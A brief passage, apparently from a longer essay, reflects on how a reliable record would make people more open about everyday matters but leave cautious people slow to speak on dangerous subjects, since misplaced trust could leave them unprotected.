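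A good record would probably still make many people more open about everyday matters, where they have little to lose if they are wrong to trust it. It would have less effect on people who hide things for gain or to look good. Cautious people might wait a long time before speaking about the most dangerous subjects. If they then trusted the record and it turned out to be misleading, no court or council would be left to protect them.
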